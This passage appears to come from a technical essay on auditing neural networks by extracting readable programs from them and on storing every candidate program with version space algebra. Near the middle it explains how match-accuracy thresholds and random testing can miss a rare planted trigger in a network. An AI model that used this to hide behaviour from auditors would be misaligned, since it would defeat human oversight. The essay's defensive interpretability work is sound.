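Discarding the longer carry formula is harmless because both formulas give the same answer for every combination of bits. With integers, formulas that fit the table can differ on other inputs. For example, x and x² both fit a table that covers only 0 and 1, but they give different outputs for 2. An auditor would want to keep both and test the network on 2.

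The programs that MIPS discards may also be the same algorithm in a different form. Michaud and colleagues show two programs for adding the last five numbers in a list, one made with the simplification step and one without. The simplified program stores the last five numbers in five variables and outputs their sum. The unsimplified program starts its variables at 198, −11, −3, 483 and 0 and updates them by formulas that don't look like a sum.

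The two programs are behaviourally equivalent. When the input is a 1 followed by zeros, both output 1 for five steps and then 0. Because both use only addition and subtraction, this shows that they agree on every list. The unsimplified program also stores the same information. Working through its updates shows that its first variable is always 198 minus the sum of the numbers one and two steps back, and the other four are similar mixtures. An auditor who compared what the programs store would therefore count one algorithm, instead of the two they would count by comparing the code line by line.

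MIPS is more fundamentally limited as an auditing tool because it chooses the network it analyzes. An auditor usually has to work with a network that somebody else trained, which may be much larger than the task requires.

Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to transformers in *Weights to Code*, but they also designed the network for extraction. In their Discrete Transformer, each attention head learns to copy one number from one position, and each small group of neurons combines two numbers. The extracted programs matched MIPS on nearly all the tasks MIPS had solved, and the method also handled tasks with fractional quantities. On balanced brackets, which MIPS could not solve, the program was right 98% of the time.

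Zhang and colleagues could also change which program they extracted by changing the architecture. One task was to output the larger of the last two numbers. A network with neurons computed the previous number plus ReLU(current − previous), which adds the difference only when the current number is larger. When they removed the neurons, an attention head learned to pick out the larger number and copy it. An auditor could train networks under different constraints to collect candidates for the hypothesis space. But these programs come from different networks, so they don't show how many programs fit any one network.

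### Translating a transformer line by line

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, started from ordinary transformers. RASP is a family of small programming languages whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Their version, D-RASP, has four main operations:

- *select* scores how relevant each position in the text is to the current one;
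- *aggregate* uses those scores to take a weighted average over the positions so far, so that select and aggregate together do the work of an attention head;
- an *element-wise operation* transforms the values at each position separately, as a layer of neurons does;
- *project* turns a variable into scores for the possible next symbols.

Transformers contain a step called layer normalisation, which rescales the activations by an amount that depends on the input. Huang and colleagues prove that if a fixed rescaling can replace this step without changing the results, a transformer built like GPT-2 can be translated into a D-RASP program that gives the same output on every input.

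That program is too long to read, because it has a separate variable for each route information can take through the network. With four attention heads per layer, each layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, from 2 at the input to 20,000 after four layers. Each head also needs a line for every pair of variables it could compare. A one-layer network becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer network becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

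The next step is *causal pruning*. The researchers put an adjustable gate on each connection in the network. Closing a gate replaces the connection's signal with a constant. They train the gates to keep the network's outputs close to the original while leaving as few connections open as possible. They do this in stages, starting with large groups of connections, so they never have to list all 16 million.

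Finally, the researchers try to replace the remaining tables of numbers with *primitives*, which are simple predefined operations such as "find the same symbol" or "look one position back". This worked for 34% of the select operations, 30% of the project operations and 19% of the element-wise operations. A person has to interpret the rest from plots of what they do.

Huang and colleagues judge a program by its match accuracy, the share of inputs on which it gives the same answer as the network. If the answer has several symbols, every one must agree. They repeat the pruning with different sparsity penalties, which set how strongly the training favours closing gates, and choose the shortest program that reaches 90% match accuracy.

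### Two programs short enough to read

One task was to find the most frequent letter in a string. The 56-line and 16,201,616-line translations both shrank to equivalent programs of three lines:

1. Average all the symbols so far with equal weight, which gives each symbol's share of the string.
2. Use each letter's share as its score, and ignore the special markers.
3. Turn the scores into a prediction, so that the letter with the highest score wins.

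For the string "babc", the network reads six symbols, the four letters plus a marker at each end. The letter b makes up 2/6 of the symbols, and a and c make up 1/6 each, so the answer is b. The larger network had 16 attention heads in four layers, but reproducing its answers required almost none of these components.

Another extracted program handles a version of the bracket problem in which the network reads a string of properly nested brackets, at most four deep, and at each step lists the symbols that could come next. The program again starts from each symbol's share of the string so far. The bracket shares alone do not show how deep the nesting is, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share can serve as a unit. The program allows another opening bracket if the opening brackets' share minus the closing brackets' share is less than four times the marker's share. It allows a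 closing bracket if there have been more opening than closing brackets, and allows the string to end if the two counts are equal.

After `(()`, for example, the shares are 1/4 for the marker, 2/4 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing ones. The depth is therefore one, so the program allows either kind of bracket next but not the end of the string. For limits of two and twelve levels, the extracted programs were more complicated variants that weighted opening and closing brackets differently. Decompiling the network for three levels failed.

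### When decompilation fails

Huang and colleagues expected the method to work on networks that *length-generalise*, meaning that they answer correctly on inputs longer than any seen in training. They trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. Networks generalised on eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, and the researchers decompiled networks for all eight. They also trained networks on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Networks generalised on 14 of these languages, and decompilation succeeded for nine of the 14. It failed for every task and language on which no network generalised, including parity and binary addition.

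Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that networks which generalise often run short programs and that the others probably don't. The pattern is strong but has exceptions. They trained ten networks for each of the eight tasks. For one task, they decompiled two networks even though none of the ten had generalised. For another, all ten generalised, but they could decompile only seven. Failing to decompile a network doesn't show that it has no short program. As they acknowledge, the fixed rescaling may not have worked.

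This limits the method's use for auditing, because networks that behave differently on unfamiliar inputs most need an audit. The researchers took six networks that were nearly perfect on strings up to length 50 and poor on the longest strings. When they required the programs to match the networks only up to length 50, three of the six networks became decompilable. But these programs no longer matched the networks on longer strings, so an auditor could not use them to explain why the networks failed there.

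In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Bakalova (2026) limits the positive result to "small models and simple tasks". The paper suggests that language models might contain short programs for particular tasks, but it does not test this.

### Do repeated runs find the same program?

The runs with different sparsity penalties are the closest thing in this work to a version space, since each can produce a different program for the same network. Huang and colleagues compared all the runs that passed 90% for 21 networks. For 10 networks, every run gave the same program. For 17, each run's pruned network either contained the published one or was contained in it, so most of the differences came from keeping a few more or a few fewer connections.

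This shows that the pruning is fairly stable, but not that the program is unique. Every run starts from the same translation and deletes parts of it, so all the runs could miss a program that is organised differently. Choosing the shortest program doesn't necessarily leave only one candidate either. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes an example in which a symmetry of the model swaps two equally minimal explanations, so simplicity gives no basis for choosing between them.

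The researchers also varied the random seed, which sets a network's initial weights and the order of its training data. They trained ten networks per task and counted how many different pruned networks and programs they got:

| Task | Networks decompiled | Different pruned networks | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| More common bit | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| More common bit, three interleaved strings | 2 | 2 | 2 |
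| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Reversing, no repeated symbols | 9 | 5 | 4 |

On the most-frequent-letter task, seven different pruned networks all gave the same program. The program doesn't record which head or layer does each job, so networks that differ only in this way give the same program. On the copying tasks, though, different seeds gave different programs, so an auditor can't safely assume that a program extracted from one network also describes another trained the same way.

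The program can change even within one training run. To copy a string in which no symbol repeats, the network can find where the current symbol occurred earlier and output the symbol that followed it. This doesn't work for 1 2 1 3, because 1 is followed by 2 in one place and 3 in the other. If no *pair* of symbols repeats, the network can look for the last two symbols instead. In this string, the symbol after 2 1 must be 3.

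Huang and colleagues found that a network performed the same copying task in two different ways during training. At step 3,300, it gave each earlier position one score for matching the current symbol and another for matching the symbol before it. It then added the scores, so the position that matched on both scored highest. By the end of training, a layer of neurons combined each symbol with the two before it into a single code, and the network compared the codes. Both versions copied almost perfectly, so a test of outputs would hardly have distinguished them. An auditor who extracted a program before training finished could correctly describe steps that the final network no longer follows.

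### Python programs for attention heads

Decompiling a whole language model is not yet possible, but researchers can try to describe its parts. For each sentence, an attention head produces a table of weights that sets how much each token (a word or piece of a word) takes from the tokens before it. The table has one row per token, and each row adds up to 1. Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, looked for short Python programs that could produce these tables from the text alone:

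1. Run the model on simple children's stories and record each head's tables.
2. Show another language model a summary of the tables and ask it to write a program that would reproduce them. Let it revise the program once, after seeing where the first attempt did best and worst.
3. Test every program in the resulting library on every head, and give each head the program that scores highest.

The library contained 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models, and cost about $150 to produce.

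The score measures the overlap between the real table and the predicted one. It is the sum of the smaller of the two weights for each pair of tokens, divided by the sum of the larger weights. If a head puts 0.7 of its attention on one token and 0.3 on another, and the program puts everything on the first, the overlap is 0.7/1.3, or about 54%.

The mean scores of the best programs were 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama-1.1B and 79% for Llama-3B. An appendix to the paper gives lower means for GPT-2 and TinyLlama, 61% and 67%. Because each row sums to 1, an overlap of 79% means that the program puts about 12% of the attention in the wrong place, and 69% means about 18%. Scores were lower for BERT, in which tokens can also attend to later ones.

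The best program for a head was almost always one written for a different head. This was true for 138 of 144 heads in GPT-2 (95.8%) and 703 of 704 in TinyLlama (99.9%).

This is probably partly because many heads do similar things. A large share of GPT-2's heads attend mostly to the first token, and programs that do this are nearly interchangeable, so a tiny difference can decide which one scores highest. But switching to the best program raised the mean overlap by 15 percentage points for GPT-2 and 39 for TinyLlama, which near-ties alone can't explain, so many of the programs must also have been poor descriptions of the heads they were written for.

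A program derived from a head's data isn't necessarily the right explanation of that head. Hayes and colleagues kept only the best-scoring program for each head, but the scores of every program on every head would be more useful to an auditor. For each head, the auditor could keep all the programs that score within a small margin of the best and look for sentences on which they disagree. These programs would form a version space with some tolerance for error, though it would include only programs in the library.

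### Replacing heads with programs

A good overlap doesn't show that the program captures what matters about a head, so Hayes and colleagues also replaced real attention tables in the models with the ones the programs predicted. They started with the heads that had the highest overlap and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average. They could replace 30–40% of the heads without a significant drop in performance on multiple-choice questions.

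Language models often work well with some heads missing, so those figures mean little without a comparison. The researchers therefore ran a *zero-ablation* test, in which they removed each head's contribution instead of replacing its attention table. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, removal raised perplexity more than replacement at every level they tested. In TinyLlama, the two had the same effect until about a quarter of the heads were removed or replaced.

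The multiple-choice results were less favourable to the programs. Removing heads gave nearly the same scores as replacing them with programs until about half the heads in GPT-2 and a third of those in TinyLlama had been changed. Within that range, the hypothesis that a head does nothing important explains the benchmark results as well as its program does. Hayes and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the most removable heads, and suggest that the programs' advantage comes from the heads replaced later.

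In another comparison, the researchers replaced heads with programs of the wrong type. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced, far more than when they removed the heads. So the model doesn't work with just any attention pattern, and outperforming a wrong program is an easier test for a candidate than outperforming removal. An auditor who uses replacement to eliminate candidates should include the possibility that the head contributes nothing.

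Even a perfect set of these programs would leave much of the model unexplained. They predict where each head attends, but the original weights still determine what information the head copies and what later layers do with it.

### What a 90% match can hide

Match accuracy measures whether the program gives the same outputs as the network, which *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls *behavioural faithfulness*. It does not measure *explanatory faithfulness*, which requires the program to follow the same steps. The researchers build a D-RASP program from the network's own connections, which is some reason to think it follows those steps, but the 90% threshold tests only the outputs.

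A program that passes at exactly 90% gives a different answer from the network on one input in ten. The 90% threshold is stricter for tasks with long answers than for tasks with a single answer, because one differing symbol makes the whole answer count as a mismatch.

Some of the published programs fall below the threshold because Huang and colleagues apply it after pruning but before replacing tables with primitives, which can lower the match further. The replacement lowered the match from 92% to 80% for one program for the three interleaved strings, and from 94% to 86% for one counting program. Most programs did better, and the average match was 95%.

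If the network behaves unusually on a share p of the test inputs, a program that omits this behaviour but matches the network on all other inputs has a match accuracy of 1 − p. Omitting a behaviour that appears on one input in a thousand therefore lowers the match accuracy from 100% to 99.9%. The program would still meet the 90% threshold if the behaviour were a hundred times as common.

The method also tends to favour the program without the rare behaviour. Pruning balances the average change in output against the number of connections, and removing a connection that matters on one input in a thousand changes that average very little. If the behaviour never occurs in the sample, the objective gives no reason to keep the connections that produce it. Choosing the shortest acceptable program adds to this bias, because a rare exception usually takes extra lines to describe. These points follow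 from how the method works; Huang and colleagues did not test it on networks with a planted rare behaviour.

Raising the threshold to 100% would not rule out disagreement on untested inputs. If a program and a network agree on n random inputs, the auditor can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 3/n of all such inputs. MIPS tests its networks on 65,536 samples, which gives a bound of about one input in 22,000. Random testing also has little chance of finding a deliberate trigger. If a network misbehaves only when a string begins with a particular eight lower-case letters, a random string of lower-case letters has about one chance in 209 billion of beginning with them.

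Michaud and colleagues used the verification tool Dafny to prove that their extracted adder is correct for binary numbers of any length. The proof covers only the Python code, so the evidence that the network does the same thing still comes from tests. An auditor could test this network on every pair of ten-digit binary numbers, because there are only 1,048,576 of them, but a language model has too many possible inputs to test them all.

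A tolerance also lets the surviving programs differ more from each other. Two programs that each match the network on 90% of inputs can disagree with each other on as many as 20%. An auditor who keeps only one of them can't see these disagreements, and might use that program to predict the network's behaviour on inputs where the other would be right.

The auditor can recover some of the lost information by reporting the mismatches along with the score. If they look random, the program may be a fair description of a slightly noisy network. If they share a feature, such as a particular symbol or length, the network probably follows a rule that the program lacks, and the auditor can add that rule to the hypothesis space. But this only works for mismatches that turn up in the test. To find others, the auditor needs to know which other programs fit the same evidence, and then test inputs on which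 the programs disagree. None of the extraction methods keeps that set of programs, but version space algebra was designed to store it.

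## Storing every program that fits the evidence

Program synthesis tools handle sets of up to 10⁵⁰ programs that all fit the same evidence, according to *Interactive Program Synthesis* (2017). No computer could list that many, but most of them are different combinations of the same parts. A tool can therefore use version space algebra to store each part once, along with a record of which parts go together.

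Lau, Domingos and Weld introduced the method in *Version Space Algebra and its Application to Programming by Demonstration* (2000), for cases where a user performs a repetitive task once or twice and the computer works out a program to do the rest. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues developed it further and tested it on more tasks in *Programming by demonstration using version space algebra* (2001).

### Building large version spaces from small ones

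Mitchell's hypotheses gave yes-or-no answers. Lau and colleagues allow any kind of output, such as a new cursor position, and build complicated version spaces from simple ones with three operations:

- A *union* pools two collections of rules for the same job. The survivors of the pooled collection are the survivors of each one: VS(H₁, D) ∪ VS(H₂, D) = VS(H₁ ∪ H₂, D).
- A *join* pairs rules for different jobs. It contains every pair (h₁, h₂) in which h₁ and h₂ each survive their own examples and the pair also fits the combined data.
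- A *transform* adapts rules to a new kind of input and output. The rule "add 3" works on whole numbers. To make it a rule for moving a cursor, the transform takes the row number from the state of the text editor, applies the rule, and makes the result the new row.

Suppose a user moves the cursor from row 3, column 2 to row 6, column 4. Three rules might explain the new row: "go to row 6", "go down three rows" and "double the row number". Four might explain the new column: "go to column 4", "go right two columns", "double the column number" and "square the column number". Any row rule can go with any column rule, so there are 3 × 4 = 12 programs, but the computer only needs to store 3 + 4 = 7 parts. A task with ten such steps would have 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, programs made from 70 parts.

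Updating the set takes just as little work. If the user next moves from row 5, column 2 to row 8, column 4, only "go down three rows" fits the new row. Deleting the other two row rules removes eight programs at once.

This works because the join is *independent*, which means that any two rules that fit their own examples also fit the data as a pair. An independent join needs only as much storage as its parts combined. Some joins aren't independent. For example, a program can't paste text before it has copied any, so some pairs of actions are impossible. The computer may then have to store every permitted pair, and the storage needed grows with the product of the parts' sizes. Lau and colleagues note that a designer can treat such a join as independent anyway, which saves space but lets some impossible programs into the set.

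To use a version space V on a new input x, the computer *executes* it, which means applying every surviving hypothesis and collecting the outputs:

exec(V, x) = {h(x) : h in V}.

From row 3, column 5, the original 12 programs all predict a move to row 6, but the predicted column varies between 4, 7, 10 and 25. The evidence therefore determines the row for this input but not the column.

### SMARTedit

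Lau and colleagues tested the method in a text editor called SMARTedit. It records the text, cursor position, clipboard and selection before and after each action. It ignores keystrokes, so reaching a word by searching for it is treated the same as reaching it with the arrow keys. The version space for one action is a union of the version spaces for moving, inserting, deleting, copying and other actions. The version space for a program is a join of these unions, one for each step.

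In one example, the user wants to delete all the comments from the source of a web page. The user moves the cursor to the start of the first comment, which the symbols `<!--` mark, and deletes the comment. After this single demonstration, the surviving explanations of the move include:

- go to row 4, column 21;
- go forward 42 characters;
- go to the end of the next "sample";
- go to the end of the next "ample";
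- go to the start of the next `<!--`.

SMARTedit gives each hypothesis a probability, and the probability of an output is the sum for all the hypotheses that predict it. On the second comment, its first guess was wrong. It moved to the end of the word "example", with a probability of 36%, because the designers had made five-character search strings the most likely and "ample" has five letters. The correct position came second, with 26%. When the user selected it, SMARTedit removed the hypotheses that predicted something else, and it then found the third comment with a probability of 93%. If it had kept only its best hypothesis after the first demonstration, it would have had to start again after the wrong guess.

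The researchers tried SMARTedit on 30 editing tasks and counted how many repetitions it needed before its program handled all the remaining repetitions. Nine tasks needed one repetition, though for one of these the researchers told SMARTedit when to leave an inner loop. Another nine tasks needed two, four needed three, and the other eight needed between 4 and 19.

The task that needed 19 repetitions was to convert an array of numbers to another format. After two repetitions, SMARTedit's program was correct on the next sixteen. The nineteenth crossed the end of a row in the array, where two hypotheses that had agreed until then made different predictions, and the wrong hypothesis had the higher probability. According to Lau and colleagues, SMARTedit would have needed only three repetitions if that repetition had come earlier. An auditor could make a similar mistake by treating sixteen correct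 predictions as evidence that only one candidate was left.

SMARTedit also assumes that the examples contain no errors. If a user accepts a wrong guess, the version space can become empty, and the user has to retrain the program from the beginning. Lau and colleagues suggest giving inconsistent hypotheses a small probability instead of removing them, but they leave the problem of storing such a set efficiently for future work.

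### Working backwards from the output

A SMARTedit user shows the tool the result of every step. But often the evidence is only an input and a final output, and the tool has to work out what the intermediate steps could have produced. *FlashMeta* (Polozov and Gulwani, 2015) describes a general way to do this and a framework for making synthesis tools that uses it.

Their method uses *witness functions*, which take the required output of an operation and compute what the operation's parts must have produced. Suppose a program should turn the phone number 323-708-7700 into (323) 708-7700, and its last operation joins two pieces of text. The output has 14 characters, so the witness function for the first piece returns 13 possible beginnings, one for each place the piece could end. If the first piece is "(323) ", including the space, the witness function for the second piece returns "708-7700".

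The two pieces depend on each other because most first pieces are incompatible with most second pieces. But once the tool fixes the intermediate value that the first piece produces, it can search for programs for each piece separately. It therefore replaces one dependent join with a union of 13 independent joins, one for each possible intermediate value.

The second piece may consist of several pieces, so the tool has to repeat the process. A 20-character output has 19 gaps between characters, and a program could cut the text at any combination of them, which gives 2¹⁹ = 524,288 ways to divide it. However, the pieces all come from the same 20 × 21 / 2 = 210 substrings, counted by where they start and end.

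The tool can store all the ways to cut the text as a graph, with a point before the first character, between each pair of neighboring characters, and after the last character. Each substring is an edge from the point where it starts to the point where it ends, and each path from the first point to the last is one way to cut the text. FlashMeta produces this graph automatically because it saves the answer to each smaller problem and reuses it whenever the same substring comes up again.

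More than one small program can usually produce each substring. A program could insert "708" as fixed text, copy the second number from the input, or copy the characters in positions 5 to 7. If each of the 210 edges has k such programs, they combine into k(k + 1)¹⁹ complete programs. With ten per edge, 2,100 small programs represent about 6 × 10²⁰ complete ones.

When the user gives a second example, the tool can build a version space for it and intersect the two. In the worst case, the number of nodes in the result grows with the product of the two original node counts, but in practice the sizes have been manageable. Polozov and Gulwani tested FlashMeta on 139 tasks of extracting data from text files. The median running time was 0.6 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an earlier tool designed specifically for those tasks, and no version space had more than 8,000 nodes. In *A Framework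 for Mass-Market Inductive Program Synthesis*, Polozov (2017) also reported no version space above 8,000 nodes across 6,464 tasks, although some held close to 10¹³ programs.

Witness functions don't work well for every operation. Polozov and Gulwani give the example of combining two 32-bit numbers with "or", which outputs a 1 wherever either input has a 1. If the output is all ones, each position has three possible pairs of bits, so there are 3³², or about 1.9 × 10¹⁵, possible pairs of inputs. For multiplication, the witness function would have to factor the output, which is impractical for large numbers.

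Version space algebra also has trouble when parts of a program must satisfy a condition together. Koppel (2021), in *Version Space Algebras are Acyclic Tree Automata*, showed that version space algebras are a special case of tree automata, which describe sets of tree-shaped expressions. Some tree automata can require two parts of a program to be identical. But *Liquid Tree Automata* (2026) points out that these can't express logical relationships between parts, and proposes an extension that can.

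### Choosing among the survivors

A tool that edits a spreadsheet has to choose one program, so most tools rank the programs that fit the evidence. Polozov and Gulwani show how to find the highest-ranked programs without listing the whole set. If higher-ranked parts always make a higher-ranked program, the tool can keep the best few at each node and combine only those.

Ranking depends on assumptions about which programs people want. Polozov calls it helpful but incomplete, citing FlashFill, a Microsoft Excel feature that fills in a column from a few examples. Users can check the results by eye in a small table but not in a large one. Polozov quotes John Walkenbach, an author of books on Excel, who expected many users to look at a few filled cells and "just assume that it worked".

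The assumptions behind these rankings seem even less suitable for networks. No ranking based on how people write programs would put MIPS's unsimplified program for adding five numbers near the top, yet that program described what the network had learned. An auditor could use a ranking to decide which candidates to examine first, but a low rank would not be a reason to remove a candidate.

The number of survivors is also useful, and it is easy to calculate from the stored set by adding at unions and multiplying at independent joins. Wang, Baluta and colleagues (2021), in *SynGuar*, used this to decide when a synthesis tool had seen enough examples. In their main illustration, the program has to replace the separators between the first four words of a text with commas. They calculated an upper limit on the number of surviving programs after each example:

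| Examples seen | Programs left (at most) |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 10⁴² |
| 2 | about 10²⁰ |
| 3 | about 10¹² |
| 4 | 304,128 |
| 5 | 304,128 |
| 6 | 864 |
| 12 | 18 |

After two examples, the tool chose a program that copied the first two characters of the text instead of the first word, because both examples happened to have two characters before the first separator. After nine examples, it was still choosing programs that fitted only those examples. The fifth, ninth and tenth examples didn't reduce the number of programs that fit the evidence.

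Wang and colleagues then used a standard result from learning theory. Suppose |H| programs are left and the tool tests them on m new random examples. Any program that passes all the tests will be wrong on at most a share ε of such inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m > (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

For 18 programs, an error of at most 5% and a confidence of 98%, this gives 137 more examples, or 149 in total. On 16 broadly similar tasks, a tool that followed the rule found the correct program 14 times, after about 200 examples on average. It found no correct programs when it used only a few examples and didn't follow the rule.

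With one program and 95% confidence, the formula reduces to the 3/n rule for testing an extracted program. An auditor who picks a program from a large set needs more tests, but the number grows only with the logarithm of the set's size. With 10¹³ survivors, about 33,000 tests would limit the error to one input in a thousand, compared with about 3,000 for a single program fixed in advance. In both cases, the guarantee covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests.

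### What could work for networks

Nobody seems to have built a version space algebra for a trained network, so we can only infer from program synthesis how well one would work. The auditor mainly needs to be able to test the parts of a candidate separately. Suppose a network works in two stages, and the auditor has 1,000 candidates for each. If only the final output is visible, the auditor may have to test a million pairs. If the result of the first stage is also visible, the auditor can test the 2,000 candidates one at a time and store those that fit the evidence in two lists.

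Input-output data rarely include such intermediate results, but a network's activations might. In the phone number example, FlashMeta had to consider 13 possible values for the first piece. If the auditor could read the value from the activations, only one would remain. Reading activations would also avoid the problem with operations such as multiplication, since an auditor who can see both factors doesn't need to work backwards from the product.

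Research on synthesis gives some reason to think that intermediate results would help. An earlier system, Editing by Example, used only the text before and after the whole task. Lau and colleagues say that SMARTedit could learn more complex changes because it also used the states in between. However, its results depended on the order in which the user performed the steps. That sensitivity was a disadvantage for SMARTedit, but it would be useful to an auditor who wants to know which steps a network follows.

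*Programming by demonstration*, Lau's doctoral thesis, extended the approach to learning programs with loops and conditions from records of their execution. *Trace-Guided Inductive Synthesis of Recursive Functional Programs* describes a tool that stores each candidate program with a possible record of its recursive calls. The tool needed fewer examples to reach a given success rate, even though users did not have to supply those records.

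MIPS is the clearest opportunity to try this on a network. When it decodes the hidden states as bits, its table constrains each bit separately, so any formula that fits the carry bit can be combined with any formula that fits the output bit. If five formulas fitted one bit and seven fitted the other, an auditor could store all 35 programs as 12 formulas. MIPS already finds such formulas and would only need to keep the longer ones, which it now discards.

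But this depends on the mapping between activations and intermediate results. SMARTedit's transforms can take the row number from the editor's state because the designers know where the editor stores it. A network's activations have no such labels, so the auditor has to assume which of them represent the intermediate result, and several mappings may fit equally well. With a wrong mapping, the auditor could discard the correct algorithm because its intermediate values would seem wrong. For MIPS's binary adder, an auditor could keep a union of 24 version spaces, one for each way to label the four clusters of hidden states, but a large network would have far too many possible mappings for this.

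Attention heads in language models would be harder. If two programs from the library that Hayes and colleagues built were good enough for each of GPT-2's 144 heads, a join could store 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, descriptions of the model's attention as 288 entries. This join is independent if the auditor compares each program only with its own head's table, but not if the auditor puts the programs into the model and checks the output. Changing one head affects what later heads receive, so two programs that are each acceptable alone might cause errors together.

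Running all the programs in such a large set would also be difficult. FlashMeta can group programs that give the same result on an input and treat each group as one program. Text operations often give identical results, but two descriptions of an attention head would rarely produce exactly the same numbers. The auditor would probably have to round the activations first, then show that the rounding did not hide important differences.

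### Using agreement and disagreement

An auditor who has the whole set of programs that fit the evidence can trust a prediction they all share, as in the example of the reader's articles. *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings* (2016) applies this rule to translating sentences into logical expressions. The system answers only if every mapping consistent with its training data gives the same answer. Its answers are always correct if the true mapping is among those it considers.

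Requiring every program in the set to agree is demanding when the evidence is noisy or the set is very large, because a single program that disagrees can prevent a prediction. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (2015) describes a more robust rule, in which each hypothesis gets a vote that shrinks as its error on the training data grows, and the system answers only if one side wins by a large margin. In an audit, an outvoted program could be the one that correctly describes a rare behaviour, so an auditor who used this rule would need to report what the outvoted programs predicted.

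How the auditor stores the set affects how far to trust agreement among its programs. Treating a dependent join as independent adds combinations that don't fit the evidence. If every member of this larger set agrees, the true survivors agree too, so the prediction is still safe. A disagreement is less reliable, because it might come from one of the extra combinations. If the auditor keeps only the highest-ranked programs, agreement is less reliable instead, because a discarded program that also fits the evidence might predict something else.

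When programs that really fit the evidence so far disagree about an input, that evidence can't determine what the network will do on it. In SMARTedit's array task, the two hypotheses differed only when the array crossed the end of a row, and the user discovered this by reaching such a case. An auditor who has stored the competing programs can run them on many possible inputs and look for disagreements before running the network on any of them.

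## Choosing the experiment that rules out most candidates

Programs that fit the same evidence often disagree on many inputs, and testing some of those inputs rules out far more programs than testing others. With a synthesis tool, the user supplies the intended output for a chosen input, whereas an auditor gets the output by running the network. In both cases, the goal is to choose inputs so that as few tests as possible are needed.

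*Question Selection for Interactive Program Synthesis* (Ji, Liang and colleagues, 2020) states this problem formally. The tool has a set of programs, a prior probability for each, a set of permitted questions, and the answers so far. It must choose the next question to minimize the expected number of questions.

### Nine programs and three questions

Their example has nine programs that take two whole numbers, x and y. The last three columns of the table, worked out by hand, give each program's output for three inputs.

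| Program | Output | (−1, 1) | (2, 1) | (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p2 | x if x ≥ 0, otherwise y | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| p3 | x if y ≥ 0, otherwise y | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| p4 | x | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| p5 | x if x ≤ 0, otherwise y | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| p6 | the smaller of x and y | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| p7 | y | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| p8 | x if y ≤ 0, otherwise y | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| p9 | the larger of x and y | 1 | 2 | −1 |

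The input (−1, 1) splits the programs into groups of four, four and one, so any answer excludes at least five of them. No input guarantees excluding more than five, because every program except p1 outputs either x or y, and at least four of those eight must therefore give the same answer.

If the answer is 0, only p1 is left. If the answer is −1, p3, p4, p5 and p6 are left. The input (2, 1) then separates p3 and p4 from p5 and p6, and (−1, −2) separates the two programs in either pair. If the answer is 1, the same two inputs first separate p2 and p9 from p7 and p8, and then separate the two programs in whichever pair is left.

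This plan takes at most three questions, and about 2.8 (25/9) on average if all nine programs are equally likely. No plan can be guaranteed to finish in two, because two questions with two possible answers each can separate only four of the eight programs that output x or y.

Poorly chosen inputs may never narrow the candidates down to one. Suppose the tool only uses inputs of the form (0, i), where i is zero or more. Programs p1 to p6 all output 0 on every such input. For example, p1 outputs 0, and p6 outputs the smaller of 0 and i, which is also 0. The input (0, 5) can rule out p7, p8 and p9, but after that, no input of this form rules out anything. Similarly, an auditor who tested the bracket networks only on strings like the training strings could not tell the counting rule from the nesting rule, since the two rules agree on all of those strings.

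### The minimax branch rule

Ji and colleagues choose questions with a rule called *minimax branch*. Write P for the surviving programs, P|(q, a) for those that would give answer a to question q, and w for the total prior probability of a set of programs. The next question is

argmin over q of max over a of w(P|(q, a)).

For each question, the tool finds the answer that would leave the remaining candidates with the most total probability, then asks the question for which this total is smallest. With equal weights, (−1, 1) leaves at most 4/9 of the probability and (0, 5) leaves up to 6/9.

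The rule can pass over a question that would have happened to identify the program sooner. Ji and colleagues point out that (1, 2) followed by (2, 1) is enough to identify p6. But four programs remain after the answer 1 to (1, 2), and (2, 1) only separates p6 from the other three. Asking (2, 1) next therefore takes 2.25 questions on average to finish, including that one. Asking (1, −1) instead splits the four programs evenly and always takes two questions in total.

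Minimax branch optimizes only the next question, so it doesn't always find the best overall plan. Finding that plan is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. Ji and colleagues prove the problem is NP-hard by showing that it is equivalent to building the best possible decision tree.

Jha and Seshia (2017), in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, prove a similar result in a different way. Suppose someone already knows the right program and wants the shortest list of examples that rules out all the others. Each example rules out some of the wrong programs, so finding the shortest list is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

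Ji and colleagues also show that, with m programs, the expected number of questions minimax branch needs is at most O(log² m) times the best possible. This bound is loose. For 4 × 10²⁵ programs, which is typical of the text-editing problems in their experiments, the square of log₂ m is about 7,000.

### Choosing from a sample

Applying the rule exactly means checking every combination of program, question and answer. Even the nine-program example would need 9 × 2⁹⁶, or about 7 × 10²⁹, checks if x, y and the output were 32-bit numbers.

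Ji and colleagues therefore wrote SampleSy, an algorithm that draws a random sample of the surviving programs and applies minimax branch only to that sample. It draws the sample from a version space algebra, so it never has to list the full set. If the sample were p1, p3 and p7, for example, SampleSy would still choose (−1, 1), on which all three give different answers.

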